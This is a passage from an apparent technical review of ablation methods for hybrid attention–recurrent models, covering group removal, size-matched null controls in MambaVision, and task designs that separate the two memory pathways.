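Michalak and Abreu (2025) draw the boldest conclusion from group removal. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, they claim "complete functional segregation" in hybrids, meaning that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

They tested two sizes of RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid with 51 billion parameters and attention in four of its 32 layers. For the needle-in-a-haystack task, they hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among essays by Paul Graham, then asked the model for it. Each model received 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the sentence at varying depths, and answers could earn partial credit. In each attention layer, they kept the $k$ heads whose attention was most concentrated and zeroed the others. By default, they did this only while the model generated its answer, so attention worked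 normally while it read the prompt.

All three models scored 0% with no attention heads left. Repeating the text and the question, which helps purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with five of its 32 heads per layer, or about 15%, but the threshold is uncertain because the paper places Jamba's collapse at four heads in one passage and at six in another. *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* (Zani, Michalak and Abreu, 2025), an earlier study of the smaller RecurrentGemma, found that two of ten heads were nearly enough.

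General damage probably doesn't explain the whole failure. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that require little retrieval, Jamba lost only 6.6 points without attention. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it lost about 42 points without attention but only six points with five attention heads per layer.

These results are good evidence that the models need attention for this task and that recurrence cannot immediately replace it. Afendulev and colleagues used a different method and reached the compatible conclusion that the recurrent state does not work as an addressable memory for retrieval.

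Michalak and Abreu's experiment does not establish that recurrence contributes nothing, because they removed attention but never removed recurrence. They therefore ran only two of the four combinations of keeping or removing each. The score of zero without attention is also what one would see if recurrence was essential for preparing a lookup that attention then carried out. Zeng and colleagues found such an arrangement, in which earlier recurrent layers re-encoded each token's identity in a general way and later ones computed attention's query. Kale and colleagues also measured a small effect in recurrent layers above the last attention layer, which is direct evidence against complete segregation.

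Some of Michalak and Abreu's other results also fit the idea that attention and recurrence play different roles in retrieval. In RecurrentGemma-2B, they changed the attention weights separately for reading the prompt and for generating the answer. The unmodified model scored 50.3%. Hiding the needle from attention during generation lowered the score to 3.7%, but switching off all attention only during reading raised it to 68.8%. With attention off during reading, only the recurrent layers could mix information across tokens, so any context in the stored keys and values came from them.

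I would not lean heavily on the increase, since the model was right only half the time to begin with.

It is also hard to reconcile with another result on the same model, in which zeroing even a few heads during both reading and generation cut accuracy to 20%. Michalak and Abreu themselves warn that every zeroed output distorts the input to all later layers, and that distortions introduced during reading stay in the KV cache.

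### The step that attention takes over

Removing a narrower part of attention gives a more specific answer. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) describe retrieval in two steps. First, a gather head condenses each segment, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the segment's last token. Then, at the end of the prompt, an aggregate head compares these summaries and copies the relevant information. They found both steps in transformers and in purely recurrent models, but recurrent heads do the second step less sharply.

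One experiment on the hybrid Zamba2-7B disabled aggregation in nine attention heads and left all recurrent layers intact. It zeroed only the last row of each head's attention matrix, which is the lookup from the final token, so the heads could still gather information earlier in the prompt. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on tasks that mainly test stored knowledge stayed at about 70%, whereas general damage to the model would have lowered it too.

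In the same study, disabling the 30 heads most important for retrieval lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.7% in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 60.7% to 58.1% in Llamba-8B, a recurrent model trained to imitate it. Bick and colleagues attribute the small drop to redundancy among many weak recurrent heads with overlapping functions. Testing recurrent heads one by one in a hybrid could therefore make recurrence look less important than it is.

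They also did the reverse, starting from a recurrent copy of Llama whose layers they had trained separately and restoring one original attention layer at a time. Most restored layers had little effect or hurt performance, but layer 17 raised MMLU accuracy from 33% to 50%, compared with 67% for the full transformer. Restoring a single head in that layer raised it to 44%. This is evidence that one layer or head can be sufficient to recover part of the lost accuracy, which removal alone can't show.

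In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used head removal to decide which attention heads to keep in a hybrid. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurt the model's recall of values from a list of key-value pairs. They kept the top heads, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the result to imitate the original. The hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks with ten attention heads, and 49% with none. Scores on knowledge tasks were about the same for both versions.

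Recurrence still played some part in retrieval. Bick and colleagues removed one head at a time from a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads. Key-value accuracy fell below 70% when they removed any one of 11 attention heads or five recurrent heads. Shrinking the recurrent state from 64 dimensions to four also lowered key-value accuracy from 99.3% to 72.6%, while knowledge scores barely changed. Bick and colleagues conclude that retrieval is "not fully separated" from recurrence. Their count of five recurrent heads may be too low if recurrent heads do overlapping work here too.

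### Benchmarks near chance, perplexity far apart

Borobia and colleagues removed each pathway in turn from two small models trained as hybrids from the start. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Perplexity |
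|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, intact | .489 | .350 | .742 | .516 | .285 | 7.6 |
| without recurrence | .250 | .000 | .261 | .268 | .230 | 268,337 |
| without attention | .214 | .000 | .227 | .341 | .267 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, intact | .568 | .400 | .736 | .512 | .223 | 5.6 |
| without recurrence | .224 | .030 | .211 | .265 | .263 | 295 |
| without attention | .228 | .000 | .214 | .369 | .227 | 17.7 |

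Removing either all attention or all recurrence brings most results down to chance, which is about .25 on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. TruthfulQA scores hardly change, but the intact models' scores were already too low to fall much further. Borobia and colleagues conclude that both hybrids use both pathways, unlike the converted models that Benfeghoul and colleagues examined.

The two pathways differ much more in perplexity. In Qwen, perplexity rises about 35,200-fold without recurrence and 82-fold without attention. In Falcon, it rises 53-fold without recurrence and 3.2-fold without attention. The 35,200-fold rise is too large to have much to do with memory. Without its recurrent layers, Qwen predicts no better than a model that gives every token the same probability. Such a model's perplexity would equal the size of its vocabulary, which is usually between 100,000 and 260,000 in recent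 models.

The factors for the two models aren't comparable because the removals differ. In Qwen, Borobia and colleagues skip whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, so removing recurrence also deletes 18 of the 24 feed-forward parts, while removing attention deletes six. In Falcon, they zero one mixer's output and leave every feed-forward part running. This difference is avoidable, since Zeng and colleagues zeroed only the mixers in larger Qwen3.5 models, but Borobia and colleagues present it as a consequence of the architectures.

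Falcon offers the fairer comparison because each removal takes out 36 mixers and nothing else. Recurrence seems to matter more there for predicting ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found the same on books with Qwen3.5, where removing recurrence raised the loss by 3.7 and removing attention raised it by 1.3. On questions that require retrieval, however, removing attention raised the loss by 5.3 and removing recurrence raised it by only 1.5. If one removal were simply more destructive, it should have done more harm on both tasks, so the reversal is better evidence than either result alone that attention and recurrence have different roles. An increase of 1.5 is still considerable, so recurrence also contributes on the retrieval questions.

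### Random layers and the first layer

To check how much of the damage depended on the type of layer removed, Borobia and colleagues also removed the same number of layers at random. Qwen's mean benchmark accuracy was .202 without its 18 recurrent layers and .199 without 18 random ones. It was .210 without the six attention layers and .206 without six random ones. Accuracy at chance can't fall much further, so these scores are almost no help in telling which layers were removed.

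Perplexity has more room to vary, and random removal increased it more on average. It reached 1.7 million without 18 random layers and 41,154 without six. The six-layer figure is 66 times the perplexity of 625 without attention, and Borobia and colleagues list this ratio as a measure of redundancy. But they also report that one of the five random six-layer draws included the network's first layer and produced a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is lower than the perplexity without attention.

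The first layer of Qwen is recurrent, so removing all recurrence deletes it, while removing all attention leaves it in place. Some of the apparent importance of recurrence may therefore come from this layer's position. Deleting only the other 17 recurrent layers would help test this. Layer position also complicates a comparison with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pure transformer. Removing six random layers multiplied the transformer's perplexity by about 640,000, compared with 5,400 for the hybrid. This might mean that hybrids tolerate damage better, as Borobia and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is weak because the averages depend on one or two random selections that ruined the model. A useful control has to match the position of the removed layers as well as their number.

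In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained sequential hybrids in both orders, which let them test the effect of position directly. Removing a layer of whichever type came first in each block, Mamba or attention, did the most damage. They suggest that the first mixer shapes the representation that later ones adapt to. Most large sequential hybrids start with recurrence, so the effects of position and layer type are hard to separate in those models.

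Position also matters in parallel hybrids. In Falcon, removing recurrence from the first third of the blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from .568 to .255, while removing it from the last third lowered it only to .538. For attention, the corresponding scores were .278 and .553. But order can't fully explain the results in these models, since both mixers in the first block receive the same input. Of the single components that Borobia and colleagues removed from Falcon, the recurrent mixer in the first block mattered most. *Hymba* (2024) likewise reports that removing the first layer's recurrent head from another parallel hybrid reduced accuracy to chance. On average, removing one recurrent head lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 0.24% for one attention head.

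### Training without a pathway

All the group removals so far took a pathway out of a trained model, which tests whether that model uses the pathway. Researchers can also train a model without the pathway from the start, to test whether a model can learn to do without it.

The two answers have a simple mathematical relation. Let $\theta_R$ be the weights that remain after an experimenter removes attention, and let $L(\varnothing, \theta)$ be the loss of a network without attention and with weights $\theta$. Then

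$$\min_{\theta} L(\varnothing, \theta) \;\le\; L(\varnothing, \theta_R)$$

because the leftover weights are one of the choices available to a network trained without attention. With ideal training, the damage from removal is therefore an upper limit on the cost of never having had the pathway. The true cost could be far smaller, or zero, even if the finished hybrid relies on attention completely.

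Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, trained a small parallel hybrid and versions of it with one branch missing. The attention branch uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores keys and values in compressed form, and the other branch is a simple custom recurrence. After 4,000 training steps, the full model had a perplexity of 240, the version without attention 239, and the version without recurrence 315. Training without attention made practically no difference, whereas removing it from the already trained Falcon model tripled perplexity.

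The result is suggestive at best. Koutsiaris trained each version once, the versions differ in size, and the test text may overlap with the training text. The models were also early in training on short passages, and nobody tested their retrieval. An ordinary transformer in the same study reached 263 with fewer active parameters, so attention without recurrence can do better than 315. Some of the gap must come from this particular attention branch or the components around it.

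In a better-controlled comparison, Lee, Yu and colleagues trained models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight recall tasks. A Mamba-only model scored 18.7%, a model with only sliding-window attention 22.5%, and the best sequential hybrid 28.4%. A recurrent model trained from scratch can learn a fair amount of recall, while the hybrids that Michalak and Abreu tested had none left after attention was removed. The two studies used different tasks, so the size of the gap means little, but total failure after removing attention does not measure how much recall a recurrent model can learn.

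Training a hybrid can prevent it from learning to use a pathway that would have worked. In Mistral-7B, Benfeghoul and colleagues first trained the recurrent linear-attention component by itself to reproduce the original attention outputs. Used alone, it then averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks. When they trained it to reproduce those outputs together with sliding-window attention, it averaged only 35.4% alone, barely above the 34.4% for no attention of either kind. Sliding-window attention had apparently reproduced so much of the original output that the recurrent component had little left to learn.

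Lee and colleagues found that further training can partly correct this imbalance. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about long texts, then tested it with attention back to the text blocked, so that only recurrence could carry information from the text to the question. Accuracy was 5.0%, and rose to 22.8% when they added a training loss computed under the same restriction. Accuracy with both pathways available also improved, from 34.6% to 38.5%.

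## Separating lost content from general damage

Removing a layer harms the rest of the network in two ways. Later layers lose the information that the layer had computed, and they also receive vectors unlike any they processed in training. Write $x$ for the layer's normal output and $\tilde{x}$ for whatever the experimenter puts in its place. The residual stream then changes by

$$\delta = \tilde{x} - x$$

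A $\delta$ that is very large, or that enters the network at a sensitive point, can spoil the answer whatever $x$ contained.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Only deletion shows what a layer contributed. Suppose an experimenter replaces an attention layer's output on the garden story with its output on a story set in the kitchen. If the model now answers "kitchen", that is spoofing, because deletion alone would have left the model without a location.

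### Choosing a replacement

| Ablation | Replacement $\tilde{x}$ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the layer may never produce anything close to zero |
| Mean | the layer's average output over a reference set | the average may also be unlike any real output |
| Resample | the layer's output on a randomly chosen input | it brings in the other input's content |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | the experimenter has to find it by gradient descent |

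Zero is the easiest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers resampling the most principled option because every replacement is an output that the layer really produces. Resampling has a cost, though, which is that it disturbs the network more. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent outputs with mean $\bar{x}$, then

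$$E\,\|x' - x\|^2 = 2\,E\,\|\bar{x} - x\|^2$$

so a typical resampled disturbance is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as one from mean ablation.

None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so all four delete the same information, and any extra damage one does compared with another must be spoofing. Li and Janson used this to estimate how much of the usual damage is spoofing when GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. At least two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation was therefore spoofing, as was at least nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing. The proportions could differ in a hybrid, but this is a reason to be careful with group removals in hybrids, most of which have zeroed or skipped layers.

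The size of the removed vector can also hide damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalization could compensate for the loss. The normalization partly did so because it rescales the residual stream according to its size.

### A disturbance of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each ablation with a control that makes a change of the same size at the same point in the network. Mean ablation adds $\delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the stream. The main control, the shuffled null, adds the same numbers in a different order. With four channels, for example, $\delta$ might be $(3, -1, 0, 2)$ and the shuffled version $(0, 2, 3, -1)$. Both have length $\sqrt{14}$, but the shuffled version has no relation to what the layer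 computed. Each layer has its own shuffle, used for every token and input.

Shuffling can put a large value into a channel that normally has small values. Kousar and Zia therefore also use a sign-flip null, which keeps every value in its channel but reverses the sign of about half of them, giving, for example, $(3, 1, 0, -2)$. This control is weaker than shuffling because the other half of the channels change exactly as in the real ablation.

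The content effect $C$ is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points. A positive $C$ means that the real ablation lowers accuracy more than an equally large but meaningless disturbance does. One shuffle isn't enough to estimate $C$. For one block of a control model, a single shuffle gave $C = 1.65$, while the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.

A $C$ of zero means that ablating the layer does as much damage as the null, which keeps the layer's output $x$ in the stream and adds noise to it. The ablation score alone is therefore not evidence that the content mattered. The content may still have been useful, because losing information and adding noise could happen to do equal damage.

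### Single blocks in MambaVision

*MambaVision* (Hatamizadeh and Kautz, 2024) introduces a family of image classifiers, built at Nvidia, whose tokens are image patches. Each model has two convolutional stages followed by two hybrid stages, and within each hybrid stage all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six Mamba blocks and six attention blocks.

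Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes. They used two classifiers with attention but no recurrence, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, as controls. Swin-T processes images in stages of decreasing resolution, as MambaVision does, while DeiT-Small keeps a single resolution.

In MambaVision-T, removing one block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points. The shuffled nulls lowered it by nearly the same amount, and the two sets of drops had a rank correlation of 0.83 across blocks. Averaged over the 12 blocks, $C$ was −0.016 points, and its 90% interval lay well within the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia had set for calling the two equivalent.

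That average is weak evidence by itself, because positive and negative effects cancel. In Swin-T the average $C$ is also small, at 0.07, although eight of its 12 blocks have a significant content effect. An absolute margin is also easy to meet when the blocks do little damage in the first place. Kousar and Zia therefore calculate a content share, which compares the content effects with the damage:

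$$R^2 = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_n}{d_1^2 + \dots + d_n^2}, \qquad c_b = \max(0,\; C_b^2 - v_b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of blocks, $d_b$ is the accuracy lost by removing block $b$, and $v_b$ is the sampling variance of $C_b$. The formula subtracts $v_b$ so that noise is not counted as content.

| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Largest content effect, either sign (points) | Blocks with a significant effect | Content share $R$ |
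|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

Relative to the general damage, MambaVision loses about as much content as Swin-T, but removing any one block does it little damage. This difference does not show that blocks in a hybrid carry less content than blocks in a transformer.

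DeiT-Small's high share also needs careful interpretation. Removing its first attention layer causes a 1.4-point drop, but the shuffled null there causes a 10.1-point drop, so the largest content effect in the table comes from a control that did more harm than the ablation. The other layers give a share of about 0.46. Some of them still show clear effects in the expected direction, including one whose removal causes a drop 4.2 points larger than its null does, so the test can detect content where it matters.

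### Following one block through the protocol

Kousar and Zia turn their controls into a checklist and illustrate it with block L2B4, the first attention block in the first hybrid stage of MambaVision-T. Removing this block lowers performance by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block, so it would rank as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study.

The shuffled null at the same place reduces performance by 1.29 points, and the sign-flip null reduces it by 1.35. Neither result differs significantly from the real ablation after correction for testing 12 blocks. An equally large disturbance with none of the block's content therefore does at least as much harm as removing the block.

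The high score at L2B4 seems to come from the size of the disturbance and its location. Removing L2B4 causes a disturbance 30% as long as the residual stream, the largest proportion of any block. At the six attention positions, the damage from the nulls rises almost perfectly in line with this proportion. Location also matters. Removing the attention block L2B5 or the Mamba block L2B1 causes a disturbance of about 19%, but removing L2B5 does 0.58 points of damage and removing L2B1 does only 0.08.

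Log-probability can change just because the model becomes more or less confident, so the next step is to check the rank of the correct class among the 1,000. This rank stays the same if all the logits grow or shrink by the same factor. For L2B4, the average of log(1 + rank) rises by 0.0238 under the real ablation and by 0.0235 and 0.0229 under the two nulls, so the nulls also reproduce the damage to the ordering of the classes.

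These results are for clean images, on which neither L2B4 nor the first Mamba block showed a significant content effect. When Kousar and Zia added noise to the images, the null at L2B4 reduced performance by 4.0 points more than the real ablation did. At the first Mamba block, the real ablation reduced performance by 4.1 points more than its null. A block that seems to contribute no content on one set of inputs may therefore contribute a good deal on another.

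### Groups and pairs of blocks

In L2B4, removing all six attention blocks at once lowers performance by 20.58 points, which is 6.96 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowers it by 3.90 points, or 3.67 times the corresponding sum.

Any set of disturbances would compound to some extent, but the amount depends on their directions. Two disturbances of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point in the same direction, but only 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling every block differently would destroy whatever alignment the real disturbances have. Kousar and Zia therefore also used aligned nulls, which apply the same shuffle to every block in a stage and so preserve the angles between the disturbances.

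| Blocks in MambaVision-T | Real cost (points) | Real cost ÷ sum of single removals | Aligned null cost (points) | Aligned null cost ÷ sum of single nulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 3.67 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| all six attention blocks | 20.58 | 6.96 | 7.81 | 2.52 |

Alignment explains part of the compounding, but the real removals still do far more damage than the nulls. The same is true in the two larger models. This is probably because blocks of the same type are redundant with one another. Under the null, all of these blocks keep working, so their content remains available.

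Kousar and Zia then removed every possible pair of blocks in MambaVision-T and calculated each pair's interaction, which is negative when removing both blocks together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Nine of the 66 pairs interacted significantly, all negatively. Six were among the 15 attention pairs and three among the 15 Mamba pairs. None of the 36 mixed pairs, with one block of each type, interacted significantly.

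Most of the interacting pairs are neighbors, so the pattern could be due to closeness rather than type. But two mixed pairs are also neighbors, and their interactions were only −0.10 and −0.11 points, with intervals that include zero. This favors type over closeness, but the evidence comes from only two pairs.

The pair results are also weaker evidence of shared content than the group results. Kousar and Zia retested the four strongest attention pairs with aligned nulls, and in three of them the nulls compounded about as much as the real removals. Only the pair L2B4 and L2B5 interacted more strongly than its null, by 0.84 points.

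The 36 mixed pairs are the most relevant result on whether attention and recurrence stand in for each other. They give no sign that a single Mamba block backs up a single attention block, or the reverse. But testing single blocks can miss backup between whole groups, just as removing attention blocks one at a time missed most of their combined effect. Testing for backup between groups would take one more run, with both groups removed, to complete the four outputs that the interaction formula needs. The evidence so far supports redundancy within each layer type but leaves redundancy between the types open.

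### Layer type or depth?

Removing attention from MambaVision-T does five times as much damage as removing Mamba, and this gap is too large for the size of the disturbances to explain. Attention could matter more, or the greater damage could be due to depth, since attention always comes after Mamba within each stage. Size-matched nulls cannot separate these two explanations, because the null for an attention block is applied at the same depth as the block.

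Models with the layers in a different order could separate the effect of layer type from that of depth. Hatamizadeh and Kautz trained several while designing MambaVision. Accuracy was 82.3% with attention in the second half of each stage, 81.5% with attention in the first half, and 81.4% or 81.6% with alternating blocks, depending on which type came first. Because these variants perform almost equally well, running the same ablations and nulls on them would be a good test. If ablating attention still did more damage wherever attention was placed, depth could not be the explanation.

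In hybrid language models, the location of some sensitive points seems to depend on where the attention layers are. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a few values in the residual stream become extremely large just before each attention layer in 12 public models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H. When they trained small hybrids with the attention layer at different depths, the large values moved with it. Deleting only the four largest values at the input to each attention layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the intact models. A recurrent layer that helps produce these values could therefore look essential when removed, even if it carries no information about the prompt.

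In a parallel hybrid such as Falcon-H1, attention and recurrence run side by side in the same layer, so depth doesn't confound the comparison. Adding size-matched nulls to Borobia and colleagues' removal experiments on Falcon-H1 would show how much of the difference between the two pathways comes from the size of their outputs.

There are other reasons not to apply the MambaVision results directly to language. The results come from one family of models with one released checkpoint per size, so we can't tell how much they would vary between training runs. Classifying a photo also probably depends less on retrieving one particular token than answering a question about where Alice's ball is does.

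### Which controls carry over to language hybrids

The random controls of Borobia and colleagues and of Jiang and Zhang remove the same number of layers or heads as the real ablation, but the outputs they remove may be much larger or smaller. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) handles this problem in a language model by removing randomly chosen features until their combined size matches that of the features under study. The same size matching could in principle be applied to layers and heads.

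Shuffling channels is riskier because, in a language hybrid with massive activations, it could move a huge value into a channel that normally holds small ones. The null would then do far too much damage, as may have happened in DeiT-Small's first layer. Random noise can also do too little damage. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared disturbances of equal length in GPT-2 small and found that completely random directions changed the output less than directions with the same statistics as real activations. Earlier work had used completely random directions as its baseline and concluded that the errors of a popular interpretability tool were unusually harmful. Most of that effect disappeared when the baseline matched the statistics of real activations. For a hybrid, a sensible null would be the difference between a layer's outputs on two unrelated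 texts, rescaled to the length of $\delta$.

The group and pair tests need no changes. Qwen3.5-4B has only eight attention layers, which gives 28 pairs, and the MambaVision results are a good reason not to rely on removing layers one at a time.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested further precautions on GPT-2 small, including where to apply the ablation. An attention layer mixes its heads before adding the result to the residual stream, so an experimenter has to zero a head before this mixing. Zeroing the corresponding channels afterwards produced scores almost unrelated to the correct ones (a correlation of 0.057), and the two sets of scores shared none of their top five heads. Mamba-2 layers also mix their heads before the output, so the same mistake is possible there.

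Huang also shows why the controls should come from the same layers. On held-out examples of a copying task, ablating the five heads that had mattered most on other examples lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. However, a larger rerun did not clearly show that these heads were specific to copying, because the difference between their effects on copying and on arithmetic could have been due to chance. Accuracy could not be used for this comparison because GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong even before ablation.

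Freezing part of a recurrent layer is a gentler alternative to removing it. Kousar and Zia replaced a Mamba layer's write address, read address and step size (which controls the decay) with averages over many images, computed separately for each position. The layer still carried information forward, but it could no longer adjust what it stored or retrieved to the image. Doing this in all six Mamba blocks of MambaVision-T caused a loss of 0.79 points, about a fifth of the loss from removing the blocks. In the two larger models, the proportion was closer to a third.

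They checked the method on mamba-130m, a small language model, using sequences of random tokens that repeat once. The intact model copied 19% of the tokens in the repeat correctly. Freezing either the read or the write addresses reduced this to zero, while the loss on the first copy, where there is nothing to retrieve, barely changed. In a hybrid language model, the same intervention could test whether recurrence selects and retrieves particular facts. It would leave in place everything else that the recurrent layers add to the stream.

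## Tasks and controlled models that separate the pathways

Size-matched controls make removal easier to interpret, but removal still damages the network. The experimenter can instead leave the network intact and design the task so that only one memory could supply the answer, or so that the two memories favor different answers. The table gives four such designs. They all use the transport definition of a pathway, so they test which memory carried the information from the context to the question.

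| Design | Example prompt | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs than the recurrent state can hold | 100,000 pairs such as mango=wood, then "mango=" | If the model is usually right whichever word it has to look up, attention carried most of the answers |
| Evidence outside a local attention window | "Alice is in the garden", then 5,000 tokens about something else, then "Alice is in the", where each attention layer covers only 128 tokens | "Garden" means that recurrence carried the place at least part of the way |
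| Conflicting contents | "Where is Alice?", with the garden in the KV cache, the kitchen in the recurrent state and the hall in neither | "Garden" points to attention and "kitchen" to recurrence, and "hall" is the reference answer |
| Exact wording or general meaning | After a long story, "Which word was on the door?" or "Why did the neighbors fall out?" | If closing a route hurts one kind of question more, that route matters more for it |

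### How many pairs fit in a recurrent state

Overloading a recurrent state requires knowing how much it can hold, which is limited by interference between overlapping addresses. Suppose a layer without decay stores $K$ pairs under random unit-length addresses with $N$ entries each. Two such addresses typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the interference in a read is about $\sqrt{K/N}$ times the length of one pair's content. This interference grows gradually with the number of pairs, so accuracy should decline gradually.

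Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured recall capacity in small models trained on lists of random pairs. Simple linear attention and DeltaNet (Gated DeltaNet without the decay) could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With a vocabulary four times as large, linear attention needed 36 numbers per pair. Changing the number of parameters had little effect if the state stayed the same size. Accuracy declined smoothly as the list got longer. From these results, they predicted that one layer of a 340-million-parameter language model could hold about 3,600 pairs. When they trained a single DeltaNet layer of that size on lists of 4,096 pairs, it retrieved 3,442.

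A good capacity experiment includes lists that fit in the recurrent state and lists that exceed its capacity. *Direct access attention* (2026) describes a sweep from 8 to 512 pairs, where linear attention can hold 264 pairs without interference and ordinary attention can hold all of them. In a hybrid, accuracy that stays flat past the recurrent capacity would point to attention, while accuracy that falls near that capacity, and at longer lists when the state is larger, would point to recurrence. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the second pattern for a purely recurrent model, which needed a larger state for each longer list, while full attention stayed at 99.9% accuracy or above.

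The design is harder to apply to a large hybrid because every recurrent layer has its own state. If 24 layers could each hold 3,442 pairs, together they could hold about 83,000. At four tokens per pair, a list of that many pairs would take up about 330,000 tokens. With a shorter list, the recurrent layers might have stored many of the answers.

The measured limit is also far below the mathematical one. A state needs a different setting for every list it must distinguish, so storing $K$ pairs with $V$ possible values each takes at least $K \log_2 V$ bits. Lindqvist and Orvieto's prediction of 3,600 pairs corresponds to a state of about 130,000 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is enough for roughly 150,000 pairs with 16,000 possible values, about 40 times as many as predicted. The attribution to attention therefore relies on the empirical finding that trained layers fall far short of this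 bound.

A recurrent model's failure alone does not establish the limit. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) found that small recurrent models able to recall 32 pairs fell to chance on four pairs when distractors separated them from the question. Varying the distance between the pairs and the question during training raised accuracy from 2.1% to 100% without changing the architecture, though only seven of ten training runs succeeded.

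Ordinary language training can leave capacity unused in the same way. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a pretrained DeltaNet a 4,096-token passage to copy, supplying the correct preceding tokens at each step. It predicted about 50% of the next tokens correctly, roughly what it managed without having seen the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, it reached 99.8% with the same state size.

### Evidence beyond the attention window

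In some hybrids, each attention layer only covers the last $W$ tokens, including the current one. A fact can still travel further than that by attention alone, because one layer can move it forward and the next layer can move it again. The maximum distance for $L$ such layers is

$$L(W - 1)$$

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, checked this boundary in a small model with three local layers and a window of two tokens, which gives a reach of three tokens. Changing a word three tokens back affected the representation those layers built, but changing one four tokens back had no effect. The filler in the prompt therefore has to be longer than the reach of the whole stack, which is 3,048 tokens for 24 layers with a window of 128.

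If the model still answers correctly, recurrence must have carried the fact for some of the distance, but attention may have retrieved it. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that divides the work this way. Separators split a sequence into segments, and the model must find the token a fixed distance before a separator and remember it until the end. Attention can do the local lookup, and recurrence can carry the result. With total memory held fixed, only the two-layer model with attention first reached perfect accuracy, while the next best ordering stayed below 50%.

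They also proved why the task is harder in the reverse order. If recurrence comes first and the attention window doesn't reach the early text, the recurrent state must distinguish between all early texts that could lead to different answers later. If attention comes first, the state only has to hold the one token that attention found.

### Conflicting answers and a neutral one

Overloading the recurrent state or exceeding the attention window blocks one pathway. The conflict design leaves both pathways available, but it is hard to set up with an ordinary prompt because both memories receive the same text. Experimenters can instead build the two memories from different texts, as Afendulev and colleagues do with cache swaps. Kale and colleagues use conflicting answers in a crossed two-hop task.

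The reference answer helps show whether a pathway contributed anything. Suppose the logits are 14 for "garden" (attention's answer), 9 for "kitchen" (recurrence's answer) and 5 for "hall" (the neutral reference). Attention's answer leads recurrence's by 5, but recurrence's answer is also 4 above the reference, so recurrence seems to be contributing. If "kitchen" and "hall" were both at 9, attention's lead would still be 5, but there would be no sign of a contribution from recurrence. The three places should also swap roles across prompts, in case the model favors "garden" regardless of its role.

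An ordinary prompt can approximate the conflict by giving the same key two values, such as mango=wood and later mango=lamp, and asking for the first. Gated DeltaNet partly overwrites the old value but the KV cache keeps both, so the answer "wood" would suggest that the model used attention. The test only works if the recurrent layers lose the first value, which depends on training. Boesch and Wee gave recurrent models a similar task, in which distractors reused the original keys with new values. Only one of ten runs learned to return the original value, but nine of ten did with a better training schedule.

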